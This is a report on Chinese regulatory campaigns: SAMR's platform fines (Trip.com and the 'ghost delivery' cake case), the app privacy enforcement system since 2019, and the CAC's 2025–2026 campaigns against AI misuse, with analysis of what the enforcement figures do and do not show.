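The crackdown did not deter Trip.com, China's leading travel-booking company. SAMR found that it had abused its dominance in online hotel booking since 2020, according to Global Times' *China’s top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026). Trip.com offered desirable hotels better placement and other benefits if they joined a "special-tier" partnership that barred them from working with rival platforms. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) adds that the company used its platform rules and technical tools to make certain hotels offer it the lowest price on the internet.

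Trip.com's conduct therefore began before the Alibaba decision and continued throughout the crackdown and for years afterwards. Experts quoted in China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026) said that scrutiny had moved from explicit exclusivity agreements to algorithms and traffic allocation systems that can produce similar effects. That may well describe how platforms adapted in general, but it explains less about Trip.com, which started before the decision and was still signing hotels to exclusive deals. Trip.com is only one company, and Alibaba and Meituan may have kept their promises to merchants. But the Alibaba penalty, the most conspicuous in the history of Chinese antitrust, did not stop another dominant company from doing much the same thing.

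The result in food delivery was more mixed. In 2025 JD.com entered a business that Meituan and Alibaba had dominated, and all three spent heavily on discounts. Based on company reports, CCTV's *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026) puts their extra marketing costs at 156.8 billion yuan (about $22 billion) between April and December. It estimates that the competition cost them about 173 billion yuan in profit over the year, as much as the whole industry had earned in five years at its peak.

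The 2021 cases may have helped make competition on this scale possible, since it would have been harder if restaurants had still been tied to one app. But the challenger was itself one of the six giants in the *Management Science* study, and no start-up could have afforded those losses. This fits Zhang's view that the crackdown left the incumbents in place.

Restaurants also paid for many of the discounts. In one promotion that Beijing's market regulator described, the restaurant contributed at least 6 yuan to a discount and the platform as little as 1 yuan. In another, a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18 yuan. Even if a platform can't forbid restaurants from using competing platforms, it can use its control over traffic to push them into cutting prices.

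In 2021 the government accused platforms of suppressing competition, but by 2026 it was attacking "involution" (*neijuan*), its term for competition so destructive that nobody profits. An office of the State Council's competition commission investigated food delivery, and in June SAMR published ten draft rules, summarized in 新华网's *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为 征求意见稿出台* (2026). The draft would ban large, long-running subsidies that restrict competition, prices below cost, and any pressure on merchants to join a promotion or pay for it. Platforms would also have to disclose their subsidies. A company that had studied the Alibaba decision would have learned not to lock in merchants, but would have had no warning that its discounts could be too generous.

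### One cake and 3.6 billion yuan in fines

SAMR's largest platform case of early 2026 began in July 2025, when a customer complained to the market regulator in Beijing's Haidian district that a birthday cake had arrived with fresh flowers stuck directly into it. The shop claimed 378 branches. Officers visited more than 20 of its Beijing addresses, found no premises at any of them, and discovered that their licence numbers were all forged, according to Xinhua's *A Cake Order That Led to a Massive Fine* (2026).

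Such businesses became known as "ghost deliveries". They took orders online and passed them to other bakers through third-party order-transfer platforms. In August SAMR took over the case and brought in more than 200 officers from across the country. Sixth Tone's *China Hits Top Platforms With Record Fine Over Fake Cake Orders* reports that seven task forces found over 67,000 ghost kitchens, some of them linked to 3.6 million cake orders.

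On 17 April 2026, SAMR imposed penalties totalling 3.597 billion yuan (about $530 million) on Pinduoduo, Meituan, JD.com, Ele.me, Douyin, and Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall. Pinduoduo's share was 1.5 billion yuan, according to Zhang Yushuo's *‘Ghost Shops’ Land Pinduoduo, Other Chinese E-Commerce Giants With Over USD500 Million* (Yicai, 2026). SAMR found that the platforms had failed to check food sellers' licences and had signed agreements with the order-transfer companies despite knowing that order transfers could harm consumers. It ordered them to correct the violations and temporarily stop adding cake shops, according to The Standard's *China fines seven e commerce platforms for 36b yuan over ghost takeaway*.

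A commentary from 环球网 describes the method as "one shop, one penalty". By treating each unverified shop as a separate violation, SAMR could reach a total in the billions under food-safety law, without relying on the Anti-Monopoly Law's fines based on a percentage of sales. A platform with twice as many unverified shops can also expect roughly twice the penalty.

SAMR also fined the companies' legal representatives and food-safety directors a combined 19.69 million yuan (about $2.9 million), an average of 1.4 million yuan a person if each company had one of each. That is small compared with the corporate fines but a large sum for a manager. Shareholders bear a corporate fine, but a personal one gives the person who supervises licence checks a reason to resist colleagues who want more shops on the app. The pollution inspections put similar pressure on local officials by threatening their careers.

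### The Trip.com case and the rest of 2026

The ghost-delivery case was one of many. *China regulatory update* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, also lists a penalty of 26.69 million yuan (about $3.8 million) that SAMR imposed in December 2025 on the livestream shopping business of Kuaishou, a short-video company. The violations ranged from unreasonable merchant fees to services for illegal wildlife sales. In February 2026 SAMR summoned seven platform operators and told them to obey the law in their promotions, probably because several were giving away money to attract users to AI services before Chinese New Year.

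Trip.com's penalty followed on 25 July. SAMR had received complaints through 2025 and opened the case in January. It fined the company 3.521 billion yuan and confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains, a total of 5.179 billion yuan (about $760 million). It also ordered Trip.com to refund 122 million yuan to hotels. Trip.com accepted the decision the same day and later listed 19 corrective measures.

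Eight weeks later, Beijing's market regulator opened investigations into four more travel-booking companies, including units of Meituan and Alibaba. The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) describes Meituan's suspected offence as unfair competition, although the headline refers to antitrust. A hotel association said the investigations followed a meeting that SAMR and the culture ministry had held for the industry.

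Some companies changed their practices without a reported fine. SAMR supervised corrections at the freight platform Huolala, known abroad as Lalamove, which agreed to stop using algorithms to push down drivers' rates. Huolala's average commission fell from about 11 percent to 9 percent. SAMR estimates that the changes will save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan (about $190 million) a year.

### Routine enforcement or another campaign

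The two big cases, Trip.com and ghost delivery, began with complaints and ended in formal penalties under named laws. The Trip.com investigation took about six months, and the ghost-delivery case took about eight months after SAMR took it over, so neither the regulator nor the companies were working to a two-month deadline. In these respects the cases look like routine enforcement. *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called the Trip.com decision a landmark in "normalized" antitrust regulation.

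The sources of the priorities and staff suggest that the ghost-delivery investigation was part of a campaign rather than routine enforcement. A district bureau that finds forged licences would normally punish the shop and perhaps refer the platform. In this case, the discovery set off a nationwide investigation by 200 officers, who had to leave other work to join it. In the annual Government Work Report, which sets out the year's policy, the premier had told officials to tackle "involution". SAMR responded in the first half of 2026 with 16 special campaigns and 39 target results, according to 新京报's *市场监管总局“反内卷”半年报* (2026). SAMR's half-year account presented the ghost-delivery fines and the Trip.com investigation as part of that work.

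Local regulators followed the same priority. In June, a week before a large shopping festival, Beijing's market regulator called in five e-commerce platforms as part of a campaign against "rat race" competition, the translation used in Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026). The regulator complained, among other things, that Taobao and Tmall had advertised "10 billion yuan" in subsidies without confirming that they had put up that much of their own money.

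Still, enforcement in 2026 differed from that of 2020 to 2022. SAMR and its local offices carried out most of it, and agencies did not compete to find new violations. Unlike in the earlier period, no agency stopped a share offering two days before trading or removed a leading app from stores before announcing any findings. A platform's lawyers could tell which regulator they faced and which law it was likely to use, but not which practice it would target next.

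Enforcement since the crackdown is probably best described as a permanent programme of special campaigns that end in formal cases. Chinese officials seem to see no contradiction in this. In September 2026 Zhu Jianqiao, who heads SAMR's department for online trade, explained how it would improve "normalized" supervision of platforms. His list, reported in 央广网's *市场监管总局三措并举助力平台经济健康创新发展* (2026), included special campaigns on platforms' checks of sellers, livestream shopping and second-hand sales. As Zhu used the word, "normalized" supervision meant constant pressure, with officials still organizing their work in campaigns. Investors who took the Politburo's phrase in 2022 as a promise of ordinary case-by-case enforcement read too much into it.

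Some of SAMR's plans could make campaigns less necessary. 光明网's *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* (2026) reports that SAMR intends to write standard rules for setting penalties in monopoly cases, so that similar conduct receives similar treatment. SAMR also wants the E-Commerce Law to allow proportional fines and the suspension of part of a company's business. An ordinary fine under that law is small relative to a large platform's revenue. If a single violation could cost a percentage of sales, a platform would have reason to fear a district bureau acting on one consumer complaint, and SAMR would not need 200 officers to impose a meaningful penalty.

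## App privacy campaigns since 2019

Privacy regulators have far more companies to watch than SAMR did in the ghost-delivery case. In May 2020 China's app stores carried about 3.6 million apps, and developers added 80,000 that month, according to CnTechPost's *80000 new apps added to Chinese app stores in May* (2020). Many apps took whatever data they could get. One engineer later recalled working on a flashlight app that accessed users' calendars and signed them up for unauthorized charges.

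Since 2019, Chinese regulators have run app privacy campaigns in which app stores and private companies do much of the testing, because no agency could open a case on every app.

### From one campaign to the next

The CAC's party office, MIIT, the police ministry and SAMR opened the first campaign together in January 2019. *Announcement on Launching a Campaign Against Apps* (Mok, 2019) summarizes their demands that an app collect no personal information unrelated to its service and explain its rules in plain language. In July the agencies' working group named 30 apps and gave the companies 30 days to fix them, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Interagency Group Calls Out Apps for Illegally Collecting User Data* (2019). Ten of the apps, including the Bank of China's, had no privacy policy. The other 20 would not work unless users granted excessive access to their data.

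MIIT started its own campaign that autumn. In its notice, it cited strong public feeling about apps that harassed users and collected too much data (MIIT 2019). On 4 November it held a launch meeting with app companies, app stores and 13 news organizations. During the self-inspection period that followed, companies corrected more than 8,000 apps, by MIIT's count. On 19 December the ministry named 41 apps, including Tencent's messaging service QQ, and gave their owners until the end of the month to stop the abuses (Liao 2019, *China Orders Tencent's QQ, 40 Other Apps to Stop Abusing User Rights*).

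At first, companies had little guidance on exactly what counted as a violation. To address this, the four agencies issued the *Determination Rules on Acts of Collecting and Using Personal Information* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2019) in November 2019. The rules are not legally binding, but app stores, testers and developers all treat them as the standard, according to *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of the campaigns.

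Jing and colleagues count three more MIIT campaigns after the one in 2019, which covered eight types of violation, mostly in how apps collected, used and shared data. In July 2020, MIIT's *工业和信息化部纵深推进APP侵犯用户权益专项整治行动* (2020) added personalized advertising and deceptive practices. It also covered the makers of software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code that developers use for functions such as maps or advertising. The third campaign, in July 2021, dealt with market order across the internet industry, and the fourth began with a notice on app services in February 2023. Each campaign added to the earlier requirements without replacing them.

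Meanwhile, the CAC ran its own checks. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2021 the CAC told the operators of 351 apps to correct serious violations, and that WeChat was among the apps it criticized. A large company could therefore have to answer to MIIT and the CAC in consecutive months for much the same conduct.

### One app's path to removal

Suppose a company makes an app that shows users a map of nearby shops. It doesn't draw the map itself but uses another company's SDK, which also contains a voice-recording function that the company neither needs nor can take out. (One of the engineers in Jing and colleagues' study had this problem.)

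Every month or two, government agencies select a batch of apps, usually popular ones, from the main app stores. A government research institute or a private testing firm runs each app and checks what data it collects. In this case, the testers flag the map app's voice recording because a map does not need it.

The agency then names the app in a public bulletin and sends the test report to the app stores, which pass it on to the company. The company typically has five working days to fix the problem. On 13 October 2022, for example, MIIT named 38 apps from 24 companies and told the companies to make corrections by 20 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published list of APPs that infringe users' rights and interests in China* (2022).

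In those five days, the engineers have to ask the legal team whether the recording breaks the rules, ask the security team to reproduce it, and ask the SDK's maker for a version without it. Interviewees said that many SDK makers are slow to reply or unwilling to change their code for one customer.

The company submits a corrected version for a second test. If that version fails, the agency tells the app stores to remove the app. In August 2021 MIIT ordered stores to remove 67 apps, including the podcast platform Qingting FM, because their owners had not fixed earlier problems such as excessive permission requests and pop-up notifications, according to TechNode's *China removes 67 apps from app store for privacy violations* (2021).

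According to the engineers, the public learns of the violation before the company receives the report, whereas in a routine case the company gets to respond first. Jing and colleagues recommend adding some protection for companies judged incorrectly or unfairly.

Fines play a small part in these campaigns. Guantao's *给APP运营者支招*, a law firm's guide for app operators, gives the police ministry's results for late 2019. Police had 100 apps taken down for correction, including some from leading banks and internet companies. They formally warned the operators of 63 apps and fined the operators of only ten. The Cybersecurity Law allowed fines of up to ten times a company's illegal gains. To impose one, an officer has to calculate those gains and follow the full penalty procedure, whereas removing an app takes one instruction to the stores.

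### Who does the testing

App stores do most of the checking before regulators see an app. Under the campaigns, they share responsibility for what they distribute, so they test each new submission and send the developer a report if they find violations. The developer corrects the app and resubmits it, several times if necessary. Google's Android store doesn't operate in China, and developers usually submit to several stores run by phone makers and internet companies. One engineer who published on five of them said that one or two would usually reject the app.

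The stores also retest apps after listing them. In 2022 Huawei carried out more than 300,000 retests in its store and took action more than 80,000 times against apps that had complied when first listed. Improper collection of private information was the most common problem, ahead of faulty functions and advertising. These are one company's figures for its own store, and they cover more than privacy, but they give some idea of how much work the ministry doesn't have to do itself.

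Private testing firms work for both regulators and app developers. MIIT organized outside institutions to run the sampling tests for its October 2022 list of problematic apps, according to Global Times' *38 problematic mobile apps revealed for infringing upon users' rights* (2022). Developers also pay such firms to check an app before they submit it, and again for advice if it fails. Commercial testers therefore have some reason to favour strict and complicated rules, which bring in customers. Jing and colleagues don't report any abuse of this position.

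The arrangement resembles the livestream tipping campaign, in which platforms closed most of the rooms, except that app stores are checking other companies' products. A store earns money from popular apps and may not want to lose them, but it has less to hide than a platform that inspects itself. Because every developer needs the stores, regulators can reach millions of apps by pressuring a few companies. The CAC's party office, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, took this approach in its own app campaign of December 2022, which put the main burden on the stores (*Rectifying the Chaos in the Realm of Mobile Internet Application Programs*, 2022).

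### What 3.22 million reviews amount to

By June 2022 MIIT had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps and had at least 3,000 removed, according to Jing and colleagues. The headline of the news article they cite has "nearly 3,000", so "about 3,000" is probably the safest figure. Either way, MIIT had roughly one app removed for every thousand it reviewed.

Those removals are few compared with the ordinary turnover of apps. In May 2020 alone, 70,000 apps left the stores for all kinds of reasons. The totals don't show whether the removal rate is low because most companies fixed their apps in time, which is the campaign's aim, or because a quick automated review misses many violations.

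The 3.22 million figure is also hard to convert into a share of the market. The total of 3.6 million apps combines Apple's Chinese store with the local stores, so it may include some apps twice. MIIT may also have counted some apps more than once over three years.

Jing and colleagues contrast this reach with the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). They write that the FTC takes an average of 294 days to complete an investigation. That average covers three investigations of discrimination complaints within the FTC's own workforce, completed in fiscal year 2009, and is unrelated to children's privacy. It comes from *Federal Trade Commission (FTC)*, a page on which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reviews the FTC as an employer.

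Reliable figures still show an enormous difference in reach. Between May 2017 and May 2022, the FTC had 80 formal investigations open into possible COPPA violations and announced 11 related cases, according to its *Federal Trade Commission Report to Congress on COPPA Staffing, Enforcement and Remedies* (2022). The equivalent of nine to eleven full-time staff worked on the programme. *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement by Examining 20+ Years of COPPA* (Egelman, 2023) reports an average of about two enforcement actions a year since the law took effect, although one study found that most children's Android apps appeared to violate it. The pace has picked up a little. *Enforcement Lessons From Disney and Four Other FTC Children’s Privacy Actions* (Cybersecurity Law Report, 2026) covers five recent actions, including a $10 million settlement with Disney.

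But an FTC investigation and a Chinese app review differ greatly in depth and consequences. Google and YouTube paid $170 million in their case. The company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete data it had illegally collected from children and destroy any algorithms built with it. FTC orders last 20 years, and staff can check whether a company is complying. A Chinese review may be only an automated scan, and a company that passes the second test is usually done until the next batch.

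Egelman reports that developers worry much more about losing their place in an app store than about the American Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and he wants the agency to concentrate on the stores and on the companies that receive the data. This would resemble the Chinese division of labour, though he doesn't describe it that way. There is a small precedent from 2019, when the FTC warned the operator of three dating apps about possible violations and the stores removed all three.

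### What the engineers reported

Jing and colleagues tried to find out from the people who fix the apps what going through a review is like and whether apps improved, which regulators' totals don't show. They presented the results in August 2025 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

The researchers joined five WeChat groups in which about 1,600 people discussed privacy compliance, and advertised there for interviewees. They recruited 15 engineers this way and three more through other interviewees. Each had at least a year's experience of compliance work and received 100 yuan (about $14) for a call of 50 to 70 minutes in the autumn of 2023. Their employers had between 20 and 200,000 staff and made apps for uses such as finance, gaming and education. The researchers stopped at 18 interviewees because the last interviews had produced no new themes.

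Eight of the 18 had received conflicting reports on the same app from different stores. Each store turns the government's rules into its own test specifications, uses its own tools and updates them on its own schedule. One engineer said that stores often outsource the testing to more than ten firms, whose results don't always agree. Reports from the phone makers OPPO and Vivo identify the code responsible, while Xiaomi's list only the general problem, so the developer has to search for the code. Another engineer could not find a reported violation on any of his own phones, because the app collected the extra data only on the Huawei model that the store had used.

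Five interviewees had seen a compliant app become noncompliant because an app store had changed its specifications. In one case, Bluetooth information did not count as personal data, but within a month it did. Like van der Kamp's factory owner, though with less at stake, these developers could not know what they would have to do to comply the next month.

When an app failed a privacy check, companies often blamed the engineers. Interviewees described lower performance ratings, smaller bonuses and overtime to meet the deadline, even where the violation came from the app's design or from a business model that depended on collecting data. Four interviewees had to work out the legal requirements on their own, including one at a company with more than 5,000 employees. In the app campaigns the regulator penalizes the company, whereas SAMR fined the people in charge in the ghost-delivery case. Managers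 can then pass the pressure down to staff who had little say in what the app collects.

Some companies responded more usefully, by starting to check privacy at the design stage or by sending each new version to a security team before release. Two engineers said their employers had brought in officials to explain the rules, and one engineer found this very helpful. Smaller companies can rarely arrange this, and Jing and colleagues think the government should open such sessions to them. Many small developers rely mainly on the WeChat groups for practical advice.

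Most interviewees who discussed the results thought privacy had improved. Six said there were now fewer intrusive apps. Seven said they now tried to collect only the minimum data an app needed, and one said colleagues who used to resist privacy work had come to accept it. But several interviewees said some apps evade the reviews.

Outside research supports part of this. Jing and colleagues cite studies that found fewer apps collecting the permanent serial numbers of phones, and more apps asking for consent, after the campaigns began. But serial numbers are what the stores' tools detect best, because an app has to request them from the phone's operating system in a few standard ways that a tool can easily monitor. A user's identity card number or family details can appear anywhere in an app, and one engineer said that the tools hardly covered them. It is much less clear whether apps also became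 more careful with identity numbers.

Eight of the 18 interviewees described receiving conflicting reports, which shows that the problem exists but not how common it is among Chinese developers. People who join a group to discuss privacy compliance are probably more interested in it, or have had more trouble with it, than the average developer. The study includes no regulators, app stores or testing firms, so its account of how stores choose what to test relies on engineers who see only the results. The interviewees complained about stores, testers and their own employers but never directly about the central government, and Jing and colleagues suspect self-censorship. The project received money from a research fund supported by Ant Group, whose apps are subject to the rules, though nothing in the results obviously favours the company.

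### Which companies comply

Companies responded differently to the same rules. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance*, examine whether partial state ownership affects compliance with the Cybersecurity Law, on which the 2019 campaigns relied. Their data come from 2016 and 2017, before those campaigns began, so the results are evidence about which companies comply with a new law, not about the campaigns' effects.

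A company with a state shareholder may expect officials to go easy on it and warn it of inspections. But the state can also appoint its managers, who may see disobedience as a risk to their careers. Lin and colleagues argue that a small state stake brings some protection with little control, while a majority stake brings firm control.

The study measured compliance using a security company's tests of every version of the most-downloaded 5 percent of Android apps in China. The company checked each version for the same 120 types of security weakness. This avoids a common problem with penalty counts, which depend on whom officials inspect as well as on who breaks the rules. The final sample has 6,211 apps from 4,558 developers, with an average of 25.6 weaknesses per app. The study also traced each developer's ownership through layers of companies to calculate the state's total share.

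They then used difference-in-differences, comparing state-linked and private companies before and after June 2016. That month the draft law passed its second reading, which added a duty to report security weaknesses and fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $75,000). The results by ownership were:

| State's share of the company | Apps | Change in weaknesses, compared with private companies |
|---|---|---|
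| None | 5,153 | (comparison group) |
| Under 50% | 769 | 0.7 more, not statistically significant |
| 50% or more | 289 | 1.7 fewer, statistically significant |

A reduction of 1.7 is about 6 or 7 percent of the average. Majority state-owned companies began to improve soon after the second reading, a year before the law took effect, while private companies changed little until legislators adopted it in November 2016. Companies within three ownership layers of a government body cut their weaknesses by about three per app, and those further away showed no significant change.

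The finding about majority-owned companies is fairly solid, though they may have had more room to improve because apps from companies registered as state-owned started with more weaknesses than the rest. The claim that small state stakes weaken compliance is much less solid. The direct comparison gives an increase that could easily be due to chance. Lin and colleagues also fit a curve to the data, which suggests that compliance is worst when the state owns about 42 percent, but the margin of error around that turning point covers nearly every possible level of ownership.

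State ownership seems to help compliance when the order comes through the owner and to hinder it when the order comes from a weaker outside agency. This would explain why the result for majority-owned app developers differs from the quick rebound at centrally owned power plants after the pollution inspections. The developers were following a priority that their own shareholders shared, whereas the plants outranked the city bureaus that regulated them.

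Financial incentives also limited the effect. Many weaknesses come from advertising SDKs, so fixing them can cost a company income. Among apps that relied heavily on such SDKs, Lin and colleagues found no clear difference between state-linked and private companies.

Five-sixths of the popular apps in the study came from companies with no state shareholder. Regulators could not influence these companies through state ownership, and the fines in the Cybersecurity Law were small for a large company. The power to remove apps from the stores gave regulators leverage over private developers that they had previously lacked.

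### A campaign almost every year

In March 2025, the four agencies that began the app privacy campaigns in 2019 announced another nationwide series, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen (2025). The new series also covered smart watches, facial recognition in hotels and the QR codes that restaurant customers scan to order.

On 2 April 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the police ministry set out seven campaigns for the year, covering apps and SDKs, online advertising, education, transport, healthcare, finance and the criminal trade in personal data (PPC Land, 2026). The targets are often specific, such as car parks that demand a phone number before a driver can pay. By 19 August, regulators had reviewed more than 20,000 apps and SDKs, according to MLex's *China tightens app-data governance, targets ad profiling in nationwide campaign* (2026). They ordered fixes to more than 4,000,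 publicly named more than 1,100, and removed or otherwise sanctioned more than 400.

| Campaign figures | Reviewed | Told to fix problems | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT, to June 2022 | 3.22 million apps | Not given | About 3,000 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Over 5,000 apps | 750 | 207 |
| National, 2026 to August | Over 20,000 apps and SDKs | Over 4,000 | Over 400, including other sanctions |

In 2026 regulators took their strongest measures against about 2 percent of what they reviewed, roughly 20 times the earlier removal rate. The earlier total covers nearly the whole market, while the 20,000 reviewed in 2026 were a selection, probably of apps that regulators already suspected or that many people use. The higher rate therefore does not show that apps have become worse. The later figures also suggest a gentler procedure than the one the engineers described. If regulators ordered fixes to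 over 4,000 products and named about 1,100, most companies seem to have had a chance to correct the problem without publicity.

The app privacy campaigns have lasted so long that they are hardly campaigns any more. Regulators have announced a new drive on apps in almost every year since 2019. They had published 36 bulletins of offending apps by the time of the study by Jing and colleagues, who call the campaigns a long-term effort. A company that cleaned up its app in 2019 and waited for the inspectors to leave would have waited seven years, much longer than a factory waits between two rounds of pollution inspections.

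Some of the campaigns' demands have also been written as standing rules. In April 2021 MIIT published draft regulations that, according to lawyers at Han Kun, combined the requirements of the previous two years' campaigns. Companies would have the same five working days to make corrections, and those that still did not comply would face penalties and then removal of their apps. The 2023 notice, which Jing and colleagues count as a campaign, reads more like a set of service standards. In its consultation draft, MIIT told companies to make apps easy to uninstall, put a working close button on pop-ups, and stop using advertisements that open when the user's phone moves slightly.

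It still looks like a campaign on the other tests. Higher authorities set the year's priorities, and a company faces a deadline of days, often without a written penalty decision that it could appeal. The agencies also reserved the right to change their priorities during 2026, so a company cannot assume the April list is complete.

The result is a permanent inspection system with new orders each year. Even if the agencies announced nothing, the stores' tests, the testing firms and the threat of removal would probably keep most popular apps under some scrutiny. The yearly notice lets regulators turn quickly to new abuses, such as those at car parks, without waiting for a new law. The stores also have to rewrite their tests, and an engineer whose app passed last month may have to start again.

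## The AI misuse campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Like mobile apps before it, generative AI soon left regulators with more products than they could inspect. A small company can add a chatbot to its app by paying for access to somebody else's model, and users of some platforms build their own AI agents, such as chat characters and assistants. The CAC responded with two Qinglang campaigns against AI misuse, in 2025 and 2026, though much of what it demanded was already compulsory.

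### Filing, safety review and labels

Companies have had to file public generative AI services since August 2023. A company that trains its own model, or runs an open-source model that nobody has filed, must make a full filing with the national CAC. A company whose product only calls a filed model over the internet registers the product with the local cyberspace office, as 朱 and 吕 explain in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026). A tool that only a company's own staff use generally needs neither filing nor registration.

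Filing includes a safety review. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that the company submits an assessment of its own service, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The local cyberspace office then consults the company over several rounds and tests the model, although no law explicitly provides for this stage. The review deals mainly with illegal and harmful content, not catastrophic risk. Pi and colleagues are unsure that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

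Under the newest duty, in force since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a visible or embedded label, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The 2025 campaign ended a month before this duty took effect, so officials who demanded labels during the campaign had to rely on older rules.

Officials learn from filings only about the companies that file, so someone has to look for the others, some of which don't know they are breaking a rule. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that connected its product to a filed model and assumed that the model's filing covered it. During a special inspection, the local cyberspace office disagreed and told the company to complete the procedure and correct the violation. The published rules also don't specify exactly when retraining a filed model creates a new one that needs its own filing, so a company may first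 learn this from an inspector.

Companies had filed 346 services by March 2025, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). By the end of April 2026 the total was 868, with another 530 products registered. (Zhuang's figure of more than 1,300 filed services probably combines the two.)

### The campaigns phase by phase

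The 2025 campaign began on 30 April and lasted three months. The first phase targeted illegal AI applications, missing labels and platforms' weak detection systems, according to the CAC notice translated in Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*. The second phase dealt with people who used AI to impersonate others or to spread rumours and pornography, China Daily (2025) reported. The CAC also acted against tutorials for "one-click undress" apps, according to the China Media Project.

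On 20 June the CAC announced results for the first phase, which Jiang (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*. Local offices carried out much of the enforcement. The Shanghai office penalized three apps that had skipped the filing procedure, and the Zhejiang office ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not undergone a safety assessment. A comparable total for the second phase is hard to find.

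Enforcement continued between the two national campaigns. In February 2026 the authorities announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of 543,000 items in a drive against unlabeled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). In March, Beijing's internet office opened a one-month campaign against five kinds of AI misuse, which MLex's *Beijing authorities step up enforcement against AI abuse* (2026) describes as more granular than earlier ones. The campaign came six weeks before the next national notice, so local offices do not always wait for one. Douyin, Kuaishou and Baidu are all based in Beijing, so a local campaign there can affect users across the country.

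The second national campaign began on 30 April 2026 and ran for four months. Its targets included "digital swill", meaning muddled, low-grade AI content, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The CAC added data poisoning to the targets, meaning the planting of false or harmful material in the data that an AI system relies on. The 2026 figures below come from the CAC's own summaries in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

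| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of results | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Main targets | Unfiled services, face and voice cloning, missing labels | Unfiled services, weak safety review, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| Products handled | Over 3,500 | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 sites and apps |
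| Content removed | Over 960,000 items | Over 6 million items | Over 5.61 million items |
| Accounts handled | Over 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Also taken down | Not given | Over 1,300 listings for AI goods, 9 open-source datasets | Not given |

Some foreign-language reports overstated the results for products. 王 (2026) wrote in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* that the authorities had removed 14,000 products from the internet, and The Next Web wrote that they had "taken down" the 3,500 products of 2025. For the 14,000, the CAC used the looser word *chuzhi*, "handled", which can also cover an order to add a label. In its national totals, the CAC used "taken down" only for the listings and the datasets.

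Provinces carried out the 2026 campaign in different ways. Zhejiang's office advised its main platforms one by one and had companies retest their models frequently, while Guangdong's office used site inspections and disciplinary interviews. Jiangsu's office opened a special channel for the public to report five kinds of violation. The campaign's effect on an AI company could therefore depend a good deal on where the company was based.

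### Why the count of products rose fourfold

The number of products handled in the first phase rose from 3,500 to 14,000 in a year. It is the product of three quantities:

products handled = AI products on offer × share that break the rules × share of violators that officials act on

The CAC published none of the three. The invented figures below show how differently the same rise could have come about.

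| | Products on offer | Share that break the rules | Share of violators acted on | Products handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100,000 | 20% | 17.5% | 3,500 |
| 2026, if the market grew | 400,000 | 20% | 17.5% | 14,000 |
| 2026, if conduct got worse | 100,000 | 80% | 17.5% | 14,000 |
| 2026, if officials worked harder | 100,000 | 20% | 70% | 14,000 |
| 2026, if conduct improved while the market and effort grew | 200,000 | 10% | 70% | 14,000 |

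In the last row, the violation rate has halved even though the count has quadrupled. Wider targets would also raise the count. A product that complied last year can break the rules without having changed when the CAC adds data poisoning to its list or a new labeling rule takes effect.

Two of these factors can be estimated roughly. The results for 2025 cover 51 days and those for 2026 cover 67, so the number of products handled per day tripled, while the total quadrupled. The number of filed services grew two and a half times between March 2025 and April 2026. If AI products in general grew at that rate, the larger market and longer period would together have raised the count from 3,500 to about 11,500 without any change in conduct or enforcement effort. That assumption is uncertain, because filed services are only a small part of the market and some of their growth may reflect better compliance.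 Still, the rise is not evidence that AI companies were behaving worse.

The 3,500 products that the CAC counted in 2025 included mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), web applications and AI agents, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). A chat character made by one user may therefore count as much as an app with millions of users. Eight days before the national announcement, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 agents and removed 820,000 posts. If the national totals include these, Shanghai accounted for about three-quarters of the products and 85 percent of the content. A few platforms there could then change the national total considerably by deleting more agents.

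The fall from 14,000 products to 2,400 between the two phases of 2026 is no better evidence of improvement. In the second phase the CAC shifted its focus from AI tools to the content people published with them, and the number of accounts it acted against nearly doubled. The counts are good evidence of what the CAC was working on and that its local offices and the platforms were busy, but very weak evidence of how violations changed.

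Measuring the violation rate would require testing a random sample of AI products against the same checklist before the campaign, during it and six months later. This is feasible, since the security company whose data Lin and colleagues used had tested thousands of apps for the same 120 weaknesses. Testing the same developers again would show how many had relapsed. Researchers would also need to know how many products officials examined, to separate officials' effort from companies' conduct. Regulators reported how many apps and SDKs they had reviewed in the 2026 app privacy campaigns, but the CAC's summaries of the AI campaign contain no such figure.

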